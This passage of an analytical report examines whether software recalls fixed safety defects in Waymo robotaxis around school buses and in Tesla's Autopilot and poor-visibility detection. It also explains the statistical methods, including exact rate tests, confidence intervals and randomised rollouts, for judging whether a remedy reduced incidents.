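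The danger to children is the same whether software or a remote assistant in Michigan made the mistake. NHTSA's letter likewise defines the system under investigation to include anything on or off the vehicle that contributes to the driving. Waymo should therefore count a remote assistant's mistake as a failure of its driving system, but not necessarily as a failure of this remedy.

The incident also shows that bus camera video can't reliably show the cause of a violation. On video, the car stopped, waited and drove on too early, as Waymo described in the recall. Anyone classifying violations by video alone would have wrongly attributed this one to the recalled fault. Video of the December violations may be equally misleading.

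### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. These are almost three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). NHTSA will judge the remedy and try to establish what caused the incidents that followed it.

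NHTSA said it had identified a large number of reported incidents and that "a majority" happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA marked both the total and the number supplied by Waymo as confidential. The only figure NHTSA left visible was eight citations from the Austin district, and it did not explain why there were eight and not two dozen. It may have listed only those issued after the fix, since the public record has seven of these, but this is a guess.

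News coverage made the figures harder to interpret. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says most incidents came after the fix, then gives totals of 19 for Austin and six for Atlanta. Both totals date from late 2025, and all 19 Austin violations happened before Waymo had finished installing the fix, but a reader would naturally assume that most of the 25 came after it.

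NHTSA had the district's list of 19 violations on file. If its count includes them, at least 20 incidents must have happened after 17 November to make up the majority it reported. That is nearly three times the seven Austin cases with public dates. The others could have happened in Atlanta or in cities whose buses have no cameras, or Waymo could have found them through its own monitoring, as it found the event of 22 September. In any of these situations, the school records would understate the problem.

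### Three ways to read the majority

The simplest explanation is that the fix failed, and updated cars still sometimes drive on because their software determines that they are in a bus's way. Public evidence neither proves this nor rules it out, but several of the later videos show a car slowing or stopping and then going, as the recalled fault would cause it to do.

The remedy may also have fixed the fault Waymo had found but left other causes in place. This explanation has the most support, because violations occurred before the faulty release and the remote assistant's mistake was unrelated to that release. If the original fault persists, Waymo has to repair it properly. If the fault is gone but cars still pass buses for other reasons, the recall was too narrow, and NHTSA could press for a new or wider one.

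The third possibility is that violations became rarer per encounter while the total grew. Waymo had more cars on the road after the fix. Its later recall over construction zones covered 3,871 cars with the same generation of driving system, about a quarter more than the school-bus recall. The period after the fix may also have been much longer than the period before it, since the first known event was only eight weeks before the rollout ended and NHTSA opened the query almost a year after the rollout. Under those conditions, most incidents can come after the fix even if it worked.

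These readings can all be true. The remedy might have removed one cause of violations and lowered the overall rate, while a growing fleet committed more violations in total than before. Something close to this is the most plausible account on the public evidence, though the drop in the rate could be almost any size.

### Waymo's replies

In the more recent of two claims in its defence, Waymo says it has made significant improvements around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. This fits the Austin record, where the last known violation was on 25 March. If Waymo's cars had kept committing 1.5 violations a week, the district's figure, several months of school without a citation would be very unlikely. So if the claim is accurate, it is good evidence that something improved.

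It is weaker evidence for the November update, because violations continued for four months after that. The count of citations may also be incomplete. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that in December 2025, Atlanta police officers who saw a driverless car break a traffic law were supposed to write a report instead of a citation, because the courts could not process such citations. The department did mail notices of violation, with $1,000 fines, for cars that passed school buses. It is unclear whether Waymo counts these notices or the officers' reports as citations. The Austin and Atlanta districts could check the claim by publishing every Waymo violation their cameras have recorded since March, ticketed or not.

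Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported the older claim that the November update made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Human drivers are a low standard, and five of them passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. Austin's district mailed more than 6,700 citations to drivers of all kinds in the first months of the school year, so Waymo's 19 were about one in 350. School Transportation News gives a much lower rate for all drivers, a little over 7,000 citations a year, which would make Waymo's share two or three times as large.

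To interpret either share, we need to know what fraction of the vehicles that met a stopped bus were Waymos. If it was one in 1,000, Waymo's cars were worse than the average driver, and if it was one in 100, they were better. The district could find out by reviewing full recordings from a sample of bus stops and counting the vehicles that waited as well as those that passed. Waymo says it considered rates for human drivers before deciding on the recall, so it presumably has an estimate, but the recall report does not include it.

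Even proof that Waymo's cars do better than human drivers would not show that the fix worked, because the cars may already have done better before the update.

### The data that would settle it

In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked for much of what it needs: the software version in use at each incident, the cause of each incident, an explanation of the car's decisions and a dated list of relevant design changes. With this information, investigators could separate the recalled fault from other causes and see whether the fault recurred in an updated car. They could also check whether violations fell after November or only after some later change.

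In the letter, NHTSA also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Regulators seldom request this count, which is the right measure of exposure for this defect.

But NHTSA asked only for each vehicle's total number of school bus encounters to date. That total combines encounters from before and after the fix, so NHTSA cannot use it to calculate a rate for either period. The answers were due on 20 January 2026. If NHTSA asks the same question again during the recall query, it can subtract the first totals from the second to get the number of encounters since then. Asking for encounters by week, city and software version would be better. Waymo should be able to supply these, because it was already tracking the rate at which its cars passed buses when it found the fault in October 2025.

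Waymo could also publish the weekly counts without waiting for NHTSA. If the query takes 488 days, the average federal auditors found in their sample, it will end in March 2028, and the public might not learn until then whether the November 2025 update worked.

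## Did Tesla's Autopilot recall reduce crashes?

No published evidence shows whether Tesla's Autopilot recall reduced crashes. Tesla has installed the software fix on nearly all of the two million recalled cars, yet within months NHTSA found 20 crashes involving cars that had it. NHTSA then asked Tesla for data that could answer the question, but Tesla's replies are confidential.

This remedy is also harder to judge than Waymo's school-bus update, which changed how the cars drive. Tesla mostly changed how its cars supervise the driver, so the benefit depends on whether drivers respond by watching the road.

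### Why NHTSA found a defect

Autopilot is a driver assistance system that combines adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. In investigation EA22002, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It set aside 489, mostly because it had too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot had played no part. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the other 467 fell into three types:

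- In 211 frontal crashes, the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. All 13 of the fatal crashes were of this type, and they killed 14 people.
- In 145 loss-of-traction crashes, the car lost its grip, usually on a wet road, and left its lane.
- In 111 steering-override crashes, the driver turned the wheel enough to switch off Autosteer, apparently without realising it. Cruise control stayed on and the car drifted off the road.

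An attentive driver could have avoided many of the frontal crashes. NHTSA determined how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them, and in 59 of those it was visible for at least five seconds. In 82 percent of the 135 crashes for which NHTSA had data on the driver's reaction, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

These drivers had satisfied Autopilot's checks on their attention, so the checks were passing inattentive drivers. NHTSA concluded in its closing document, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), that the checks were too weak for a system that invited so much confidence. Tesla was also an outlier among manufacturers. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from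 taking part in the driving.

NHTSA based this finding on how the crashes happened, because gaps in Tesla's crash telemetry left the true crash rate uncertain. That is a reasonable way to establish a defect, but it left no reliable crash rate from before the recall to compare with the rate afterward.

### What Tesla changed

Tesla filed recall 23V838 on 12 December 2023, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy:

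1. A new option lets the driver engage Autopilot with one pull of the control instead of two. With this option on, overriding the steering also switches off cruise control. The car then slows down noticeably, which should tell the driver to take over.
2. Away from highways, Autopilot demands more attention as the car approaches traffic controls, such as traffic lights.
3. Autopilot monitors the driver more closely just after the driver engages it, because some drivers stopped paying attention at once.
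4. Drivers lose the use of Autopilot for a week if it has had to cut them off three or five times for inattention. The number depends on whether the cabin camera, which watches the driver, is available. This gives drivers a reason to avoid repeated warnings.
5. On the Model 3 and Model Y, the attention warning has larger text and appears higher on the centre screen, where the driver is more likely to see it.

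The first part of the remedy addresses steering-override crashes, and the other four should mainly help with frontal crashes. No part directly addresses loss of traction. A more attentive driver might slow down on a wet road, but NHTSA found that cars generally left the lane almost immediately after losing grip, which leaves the driver little time to react. If the remedy prevented half of the frontal and steering-override crashes and none of the others, the total would fall by only about a third.

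### Twenty crashes with the remedy installed

NHTSA closed EA22002 on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query, RQ24009, the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the opening document, cites crashes after the remedy and preliminary tests of remedied cars. The 20 crashes were divided among the three types in almost the same proportions as before:

| Crash type | Before the recall | With the remedy installed |
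|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Loss of traction | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Steering override | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

These crashes show that the remedy did not prevent every crash of the kind it targeted, but they are not enough to tell whether such crashes became rarer, because NHTSA did not publish how many miles the remedied cars had driven on Autopilot.

If the remedy had halved frontal and steering-override crashes and had not affected other crashes, loss of traction would have caused nearly half of the remaining crashes. The chance of seeing six or fewer such crashes in a group of 20 would be about 9 percent. This is weak evidence that the remedy did not have that large an effect on attention. It is weak partly because Tesla also released a separate update to prevent loss-of-traction crashes, which may have kept their share down.

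The raw count could also make the remedy look more effective than it was, because after the recall NHTSA counted only crashes of cars that had the remedy, and Tesla was still installing it. NHTSA had found 216 crashes of these types in roughly a year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. It counted 20 in the four and a half months after Tesla filed the recall, or fewer than five a month, an apparent fall of about three quarters.

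Crash reports can also arrive late. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) mentions a fatal crash on 28 November 2023 that Tesla reported on 27 June 2024. That crash involved a different Tesla driver assistance system, but if reports on Autopilot crashes took as long, a count made in April 2024 would have missed many of them.

NHTSA recorded no injuries in the 20 crashes. That is encouraging, but even at the earlier rates of injury and death, there would be at least a 13 percent chance that 20 crashes included neither.

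### NHTSA's other doubts about the remedy

NHTSA's test centre compared cars with and without the remedy, covering the cabin camera in the remedied car. It found no difference in when the sequence of warnings began. This suggests that drivers can avoid at least some of the stricter supervision by covering the camera. It may also mean that the remedy did little for older cars without a cabin camera, though NHTSA did not say so. The result does not apply to cars with a working, uncovered camera, which the remedy may have improved. NHTSA called the testing preliminary and did not publish the number of runs.

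The one-pull option was off by default in cars that received the remedy as an update. Owners had to find it in a menu to turn it on, and they could turn it off again, even while driving. This is a serious weakness because the option was the only part of the remedy aimed specifically at steering-override crashes. Drivers who don't realise that Autosteer can switch off while cruise control stays on have little reason to look for a setting that prevents it.

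After releasing the remedy, Tesla also adjusted the sensitivity of the closer monitoring that follows engagement and the length of time over which the system samples the driver's behaviour. Two cars that both count as remedied may therefore have monitored their drivers differently. NHTSA did not say whether the changes made the monitoring stricter or more lenient.

Finally, Tesla had released updates outside the recall that dealt with related problems. One was meant to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, when a car's tyres lose contact with a wet road. The other addressed high-speed collisions in lanes where traffic must turn. NHTSA had raised these problems with Tesla before the recall and wanted to know why the company had left the updates out. The separate updates also make it harder to tell whether the recall reduced crashes, since a fall in crashes on wet roads could be due to the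 hydroplaning update even if the recall remedy did nothing.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla for

The letter of 6 May 2024 contains 17 requests. Together they make a good working standard for the evidence that a company should be able to produce after a software remedy. The most useful requests are these:

| NHTSA asked for | What an analyst could work out |
|---|---|
| The date each car was sent the remedy and the date it was installed | Which cars had the remedy in any given week |
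| Miles driven on Autopilot each week with the remedy and without it | Crashes per mile in each group, and so the rate ratio |
| For every known crash, the software version and whether the car had the remedy | Which crashes belong to each group, and whether later versions did better |
| Warnings displayed each week, with the remedy and without it | Whether the remedy changed how often cars warned their drivers |
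| Strikes and suspensions each week | How many drivers the penalties reached, and whether they reoffended |
| The number of cars with the one-pull option on or off each week | How many drivers actually had that part of the remedy |
| Any predicted effectiveness for each part, and how Tesla calculated it | Whether the results matched what Tesla expected |
| The expected and actual crash reduction from each update outside the recall | How much of an improvement might be due to those updates |

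The mileage data would be the most valuable. Suppose that during the rollout, cars with the remedy had 12 crashes in 60 million Autopilot miles, and cars without it had 10 crashes in 25 million. These invented figures give rates of 0.2 and 0.4 crashes per million miles, so the rate ratio would be 0.5 and the remedy 50 percent effective. Both groups would have driven in the same weeks, so a mild winter could not explain the difference. However, owners who install updates late may drive differently, so an analyst would need to check whether the groups' crash rates already differed before the rollout.

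Records of individual crashes would help explain the result. NHTSA asked how many warnings each driver had received during the drive and how long before impact the last one appeared. If drivers often crashed seconds after responding to a warning, responding did not mean they were paying attention. If they crashed after several minutes without a warning, the system probably wasn't checking often enough.

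NHTSA asked whether Tesla had predicted how effective each part of the remedy would be and, if so, asked for the percentage. A prediction is valuable because the company commits to it before the results are known. If Tesla expected the larger text to prevent 2 percent of crashes, failing to detect an effect would be unsurprising. If it expected the suspensions to prevent 40 percent, it should be clear fairly quickly if they didn't. If Tesla made no prediction, NHTSA would learn that the company chose the remedy without estimating its effect.

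The agency also asked how Tesla learns of crashes and when those methods changed. Without this information, an analyst could mistake a change in how many crashes Tesla detects for a change in how many happen.

In the letter, investigators asked Tesla for the type of road on which each crash happened, but not for mileage broken down by road type or weather. They therefore could not calculate crashes per mile on wet roads or away from highways, where the second part of the remedy applies.

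The Autopilot mileage also excludes Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver assistance system. A driver who switched to it after a suspension would no longer appear in the Autopilot figures, even if Full Self-Driving was no safer for that driver. NHTSA seems to have anticipated this, because it asked when each car had Full Self-Driving, including free trials.

### What Tesla has disclosed

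NHTSA received Tesla's first answers on 1 July 2024. Tesla requested confidential treatment for all of them, so no public version is available, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). NHTSA gave Tesla until 28 August to answer seven other questions, including those on predicted effectiveness, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024). NHTSA (2024) then allowed another week for documents on the updates outside the recall, because Tesla reported technical difficulties.

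NHTSA had published no decision on the query by early December 2026, more than 950 days after opening it, against a target of 120 days. Reports in 2026 that NHTSA had closed a Tesla investigation can be mistaken for news of this query. For example, *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates* (Goytia, 2026) is about Actually Smart Summon.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 percent, by January 2026. The first quarterly report, in May 2024, already showed 90 percent. These figures probably overstate even installation, because a car counts as remedied whether or not its owner has ever switched on the one-pull option. The true completion rate for that part could be far lower.

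Neither Tesla nor NHTSA has published a figure for the remedy's effectiveness. Tesla publishes crash rates for Autopilot, but they usually count only crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and Tesla has revised them after publication. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) compared the original and revised figures for 14 quarters between 2018 and 2021. The revisions ranged from a 10.8 percent reduction in the crash rate to a 12.7 percent increase, so a revision alone could make a 10 percent improvement appear or disappear in the published figures.

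Individual crash reports are not much help either. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted the reasons they were stationary from the public reports. Companies may have legitimate reasons to keep parts of their engineering documents secret, but those reasons don't seem to apply to total miles and total crashes, with and without a safety remedy.

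### Do stricter warnings make drivers pay attention?

Independent research suggests that warnings change what drivers do, but not always as intended. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, studied this with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) followed 14 people who had never used a system like Autopilot as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month.

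The drivers covered about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or roughly one every three miles. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that between the first week and the fourth, initial warnings per mile rose by 26 percent, while the rate of warnings that escalated because the driver was slow to respond fell by 64 percent.

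The drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things around the time of each warning, though they would seem to have become much more attentive if judged only by the escalations. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to nudge the wheel.

Given this finding, if the data that NHTSA requested show fewer suspensions after the recall, drivers might have been watching the road, or they might have learned how to avoid suspension. An analyst would need camera recordings of where drivers were looking, or crash rates, to tell which.

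In the same study, Autopilot locked drivers out for the rest of a trip 16 times, and 12 of those lockouts involved the same person. If Tesla's customers behave similarly, the one-week suspension may restrain a few persistent offenders but have little effect on the many drivers who respond to each warning in time. The suspension could still be worthwhile, since those few may be unusually dangerous.

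The study is limited evidence about the recall because it had only fourteen drivers, and their cars checked attention with only a steering-wheel sensor, without using a camera. Mueller and colleagues are also more optimistic than their results might lead readers to expect. They conclude that robust safeguards could encourage safer driving because people learned the system's limits so quickly. Drivers can satisfy a steering-wheel sensor by nudging the wheel, but a camera that tracks their eyes would be harder to fool, provided they cannot cover it.

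A second study came closer to testing an update. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent Volvos to 29 volunteers for four weeks each, and Volvo updated the cars twice during the study. The second update made the warnings more urgent, with an icon that turned from amber to red and tones that became more insistent. The first two groups of drivers spent 13.4 and 11.8 percent of their highway time on distracting tasks such as eating or handling a phone. The third group, which had the stronger warnings, spent 22.6 percent.

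The researchers said they could not attribute the differences to the software, because they had recruited people who drove more on highways for the third group and had given them training that emphasised the system's benefits. The results therefore don't show that the stronger warnings made drivers worse. The same problem could arise with Tesla's recall if the people using Autopilot after the remedy differed from those using it before.

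Neither study shows that the recall failed, and no independent study has measured its effect on crashes. But the results make it unwise to assume that more frequent or more prominent warnings will reduce crashes by any particular amount.

### The update for poor visibility

A later NHTSA investigation concerns an update to Full Self-Driving, which requires constant supervision. Sun glare, fog or dust can obscure the view of the cameras the system relies on, so Tesla added software that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which this software may have failed, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026.

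Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine known crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This could mean that the update would have prevented all three, which is still only a third of the known crashes, or that the drivers would have received a warning slightly sooner and crashed anyway.

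The estimate is still useful evidence because it comes from assessing whether the new software would have handled real failures differently. But it depends on Tesla's judgement and on which crashes Tesla could find. The company told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes some went unreported. If the missing crashes involved different conditions, the share the update could affect might be higher or lower than a third.

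In March 2026, almost 21 months after Tesla started work on the update, NHTSA still did not know when the company had released it or which cars had it. Without a release date, an analyst cannot compare crashes before and after the update. The agency was concerned that the detection software failed to warn drivers properly in both its original and updated forms, and it planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

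NHTSA tried to fill these gaps with a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for the expected and actual reduction in crash rate from each relevant change, and whether each car that crashed had two named updates. It also asked how often the detection software had correctly spotted poor visibility, missed it or raised a false alarm. Answers were due on 12 August 2026.

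This letter is weaker than the one about Autopilot in one respect. It requests monthly mileage for each driving mode, including Full Self-Driving and manual driving, but not separate figures for miles driven with and without an update. Investigators could estimate the split from release dates, but the estimate would be rough for an update that reaches cars gradually.

The letter also shows that in 2024 Tesla changed the warning for poor visibility from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers can learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. But software that detects fog more reliably may not prevent more crashes if drivers are less likely to notice its warning. To find out, NHTSA would need to measure both how often the software detects fog and how quickly drivers take over after each version of the warning.

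## How large must a fall in incidents be to count as evidence?

The size of fall needed depends mostly on the number of incidents. If exposure is the same before and after an update, a 75 percent fall from 4 incidents to 1 is weak evidence, because chance alone would split five incidents at least that unevenly more than a third of the time. For the same percentage fall from 12 to 3, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 28, and for a fall from 400 to 100, practically never.

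### From two counts to a p-value

In an invented example, a robotaxi company's cars illegally pass 12 stopped school buses in 40,000 encounters before an update and 3 in 40,000 after it. The rate falls from 3 to 0.75 per 10,000 encounters, so the rate ratio is 0.25 and the update's effectiveness is 1 − 0.25, or 75 percent.

The first step in testing whether chance could explain the fall is to assume that the update had no effect. Because exposure was equal, each of the 15 incidents would then be as likely to come before the update as after it, like a coin toss. This gives 32,768 equally likely before-and-after sequences. In 1 + 15 + 105 + 455 = 576 of them, three or fewer incidents come after the update, so the chance of that is 576 ÷ 32,768, or 0.0176. Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of 0.035.

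This is the exact test for comparing two rates. Fay (2022), in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, gives the general version, which also works when exposure differs. If R is the rate ratio, the expected share of incidents after the remedy is:

share after = (R × exposure after) ÷ (exposure before + R × exposure after)

If the fix did nothing, R is 1 and the later period's expected share of incidents equals its share of total exposure. The analyst then calculates how unlikely the actual count would be if each incident had that chance of falling in the later period.

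A p-value of 0.035 means that a useless remedy would produce a split at least this uneven 3.5 percent of the time. It does not mean that there is a 3.5 percent chance that the remedy failed. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05, but this threshold is arbitrary. One more incident after the update would have raised the p-value in the example to 0.077, yet the remedy would have been almost as promising.

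The table shows the smallest fall that meets the convention when exposure is equal.

| Incidents before | Most incidents after that still give p < 0.05 | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 100% |
| 12 | 3 | 75% |
| 20 | 8 | 60% |
| 50 | 31 | 38% |
| 100 | 73 | 27% |
| 400 | 345 | 14% |

With five incidents or fewer beforehand, even a fall to zero is not significant unless the later period has more exposure.

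The test assumes that incidents are independent. If six of the 12 early violations happened at one badly placed bus stop that the school district then moved, the data contain much less information than 12 separate failures would.

Statisticians also have more than one way to define a two-sided p-value when exposure is unequal. Fay (2010), in *Two-sided Exact Tests and Matching Confidence Intervals for Discrete Data*, compares 2 harmful drug reactions among 17,877 patients with 10 among 20,000. A standard statistics program gave a p-value of 0.042, which is significant at the 0.05 level, while doubling the smaller tail, as above, gave 0.061. A company should name its method before it sees the data so that it can't pick the more flattering result afterwards.

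### How effective could the remedy really be?

A p-value does not show how well the remedy works. For that, an analyst needs a confidence interval, the range of rate ratios that are reasonably compatible with the data. The exact method first finds the range for the share of incidents that fall after the remedy. Three out of 15 is 20 percent, and its 95 percent interval runs from 4.3 to 48.1 percent. The analyst then converts each end into a rate ratio:

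R = (exposure before × share after) ÷ (exposure after × (1 − share after))

With equal exposure, the ends of the interval are 0.043 ÷ 0.957 = 0.045 and 0.481 ÷ 0.519 = 0.93. The remedy could therefore have prevented anywhere from 7 to 95 percent of violations. The number of violations did fall by 75 percent, but a regulator who took that figure as the remedy's effect could be badly wrong.

More incidents narrow the interval, and a company can estimate in advance how many it needs. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result with equal exposure, the number of incidents in the period before the remedy should be roughly:

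incidents before = 7.85 × (1 + 1/R) ÷ (ln R)²

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 7.85 comes from the chosen thresholds of 80 percent and 0.05. Detecting the effect of a remedy that prevents 75 percent of incidents requires about 20 incidents in the period before it. A remedy that prevents half requires 49, and one that prevents 20 percent requires 355. At 3 violations per 10,000 encounters, reaching those counts takes about 68,000, 163,000 and 1.2 million encounters in each period. The invented company had only 40,000. Even if its remedy prevented 75 percent of violations, a comparison of that size would reach significance less than 60 percent of the time. A non-significant result from a small fleet is therefore poor evidence that a remedy failed.

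### When no incidents follow the fix

A company may report no incidents since an update. By the rule of three, if no incidents occur in n encounters, the incident rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. If each encounter has probability p of an incident, the chance of none in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, and is smaller still at higher rates.

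In the example, the old rate was 3 per 10,000. To show that the rate at least halved, to 1.5 per 10,000 or less, the company needs 3/n to be no more than 0.00015, so n must be at least 20,000 encounters without an incident. This treats the old rate as exactly known, but it was estimated from 12 incidents. The exact test allows for that uncertainty and raises the requirement to about 23,000. A single incident after the fix makes a larger difference, because it replaces the 3 in the rule with about 4.7 and raises the requirement from 20,000 encounters to nearly 32,000.

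Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Another medical guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same advice applies to vehicles. If cameras catch only half of all violations, 20,000 encounters without a recorded violation provide about as much evidence as 10,000 would if the cameras caught every violation, which is too few to show that the rate halved.

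Zero incidents also make the rate ratio zero, which looks like perfect effectiveness. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* argues that a zero beside a moderate number of events in the other group is clear evidence of a difference, although some researchers conclude that they cannot say anything about the ratio in such cases. If the invented company had gone from 12 violations to none in another 40,000 encounters, the 95 percent interval for the ratio would run from 0 to 0.36. This would be strong evidence that the remedy prevented at least 64 percent of violations, but it would not show that the remedy prevented all of them.

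### Why "most incidents came after the fix" settles little

NHTSA has said that most of the school-bus incidents it identified for Waymo happened after the remedy. The formula for the share of incidents shows that this reveals little unless we also know the exposure before and after the remedy. The exposures in this table are assumed values, not estimates of Waymo's actual exposure.

| Exposure after the fix, compared with before | Share of incidents after, if the rate did not change | If the rate halved | If the rate fell by 75% |
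|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| Twice as much | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Four times as much | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| Eight times as much | 89% | 80% | 67% |

If exposure is four times as large after the fix as before it, an unchanged incident rate would put 80 percent of all incidents after the fix. Even if the fix prevented three quarters of the incidents that would otherwise have occurred, half of all incidents would still come after it. If 60 percent came after the fix, the rate ratio would be (1 × 0.6) ÷ (4 × 0.4) = 0.375, a fall of 62.5 percent in the rate. With equal exposure, the same 60 percent would mean that the rate had risen by half.

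### A significant result from incomplete mileage

A very small p-value is not evidence that a fix worked if the exposure figures are wrong. A good example is NHTSA's first investigation of Autopilot. NHTSA (2017) reported that the crash rate of Tesla's cars fell by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer. Autosteer was a new feature rather than a fix, but NHTSA used the simple before-and-after comparison described above.

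NHTSA published the crash rates without the counts or the miles. Quality Control Systems Corp., a statistics firm, sued for the data and reported them in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). NHTSA had counted 86 crashes with airbag deployments in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles after. The rate ratio is 0.61, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.79 and a p-value well below 0.001. If the figures were sound, chance alone would very rarely produce a fall this large.

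NHTSA's crash rate before Autosteer was inflated because, for 18 of the 86 earlier crashes, it had counted the crash but no miles before Autosteer for the group of cars involved. Without those groups, there were 68 crashes in 64.7 million miles before Autosteer and 109 in 116.1 million after. The fall in the crash rate shrinks from 39 percent to 11 percent, and the interval for the ratio of the two rates, about 0.66 to 1.21, now includes no change.

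Many of the remaining cars also had a gap in their mileage records around the time of installation. Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had complete records, and their crash rate rose by 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Quality Control Systems Corp. did not fully trust those records either, partly because they implied that cars driven further were less likely to crash. The data therefore do not show whether Autosteer made driving safer or more dangerous. According to the firm, by May 2018 NHTSA was calling its own comparison "cursory".

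### Comparing against the earlier trend

Even with accurate counts and miles, a before-and-after comparison can mislead if the incident rate was already changing. Suppose many small improvements cut a company's violation rate by 10 percent every month. The average rate for the six months after an update will then be 47 percent below the average for the six months before it (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53), even if the update did nothing.

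An interrupted time series deals with this by estimating the earlier trend and measuring the departure from it. The analyst calculates the rate for each week or month and fits an equation such as:

ln(rate) = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since the fix

Here "after" is 0 before the fix and 1 afterwards, and "months since the fix" is 0 until the fix. The coefficient b describes the existing trend, c the immediate change in the rate, and d any change in the trend. The rate ratio at the moment of the fix is e raised to the power c, so if c is −0.69, the rate halved immediately.

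The main assumption is that the earlier trend would have continued without the fix. Checking this requires a long run of data from before the fix, which a regulator often lacks because a dangerous defect should not be left unfixed for a year to establish its trend. Waymo, for example, finished installing its school-bus fix only eight weeks after the first event it traced to the fault.

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS that analyses insurance claims, had a similar difficulty when it compared claims for the Tesla Model S before and after Tesla switched Autopilot on by over-the-air update in October 2015. IIHS's *Reality check* (2018) reports that claims for damage to the Tesla fell by 13 percent, while claims for injuries and for damage to other people's property did not change. HLDI had only nine months of earlier data, too little to cover every season,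 and could not tell which cars had Autopilot. The 13 percent fall could reflect a real benefit, but it is weak evidence that Autopilot prevented injuries.

### Comparing against vehicles without the fix

If some vehicles do not get the update, they show what else changed over the same period. The difference-in-differences method subtracts their change from the change in the updated vehicles. For incident rates, it is usually better to divide:

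R = (updated group's rate after ÷ before) ÷ (comparison group's rate after ÷ before)

Suppose violations fall from 3 to 1.2 per 10,000 encounters in cities that get an update, a ratio of 0.4, and from 4 to 3.2 in cities still waiting for it, a ratio of 0.8. The update's rate ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, so its effectiveness is 50 percent, not the 60 percent calculated from the updated cities alone. The two groups can start at different rates, but the method assumes that their rates would have changed by the same proportion without the update.

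After the learned speed-limit system described in the first section was introduced, crashes fell to 0.86 times their earlier level under the conditions that activate it and rose to 1.12 times under the conditions that leave it inactive. Dividing 0.86 by 1.12 gives 0.77, which implies that the system reduced crashes by about 23 percent, compared with the 14 percent suggested by a simple before-and-after comparison. The larger figure is right only if crashes would have risen by the same proportion under both sets of conditions without the system.

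*Bayesian causal inference in automotive software engineering and online evaluation* (2022) recommends the method for vehicle software whose performance varies with the weather or the time of week. Liu, Mattos and colleagues, several of whom worked at Volvo Cars, used vehicles on the old software as the comparison group. Anything that affects both groups equally then cancels out, even if nobody measured it. NHTSA could also have used a comparison group in 2017. Quality Control Systems Corp. pointed out that there were Teslas of the same models and years without Autopilot, but NHTSA asked for data only on those that had it.

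### Choosing the order of a rollout at random

The most convincing comparison comes from a staged rollout in which a computer picks at random which vehicles get the update first. The procedure is simple:

1. List the vehicles, or whole depots if vehicles at a depot share the same routes.
2. Randomly assign half to the early group and update them.
3. Count incidents and exposure in both groups over the same weeks, using the same cameras and definitions.
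4. Calculate the rate ratio and apply the exact test, with the early group in place of "after" and the late group in place of "before". If the company randomised depots, it should compare the depots' rates, because incidents at one depot may not be independent.
5. Update the rest.

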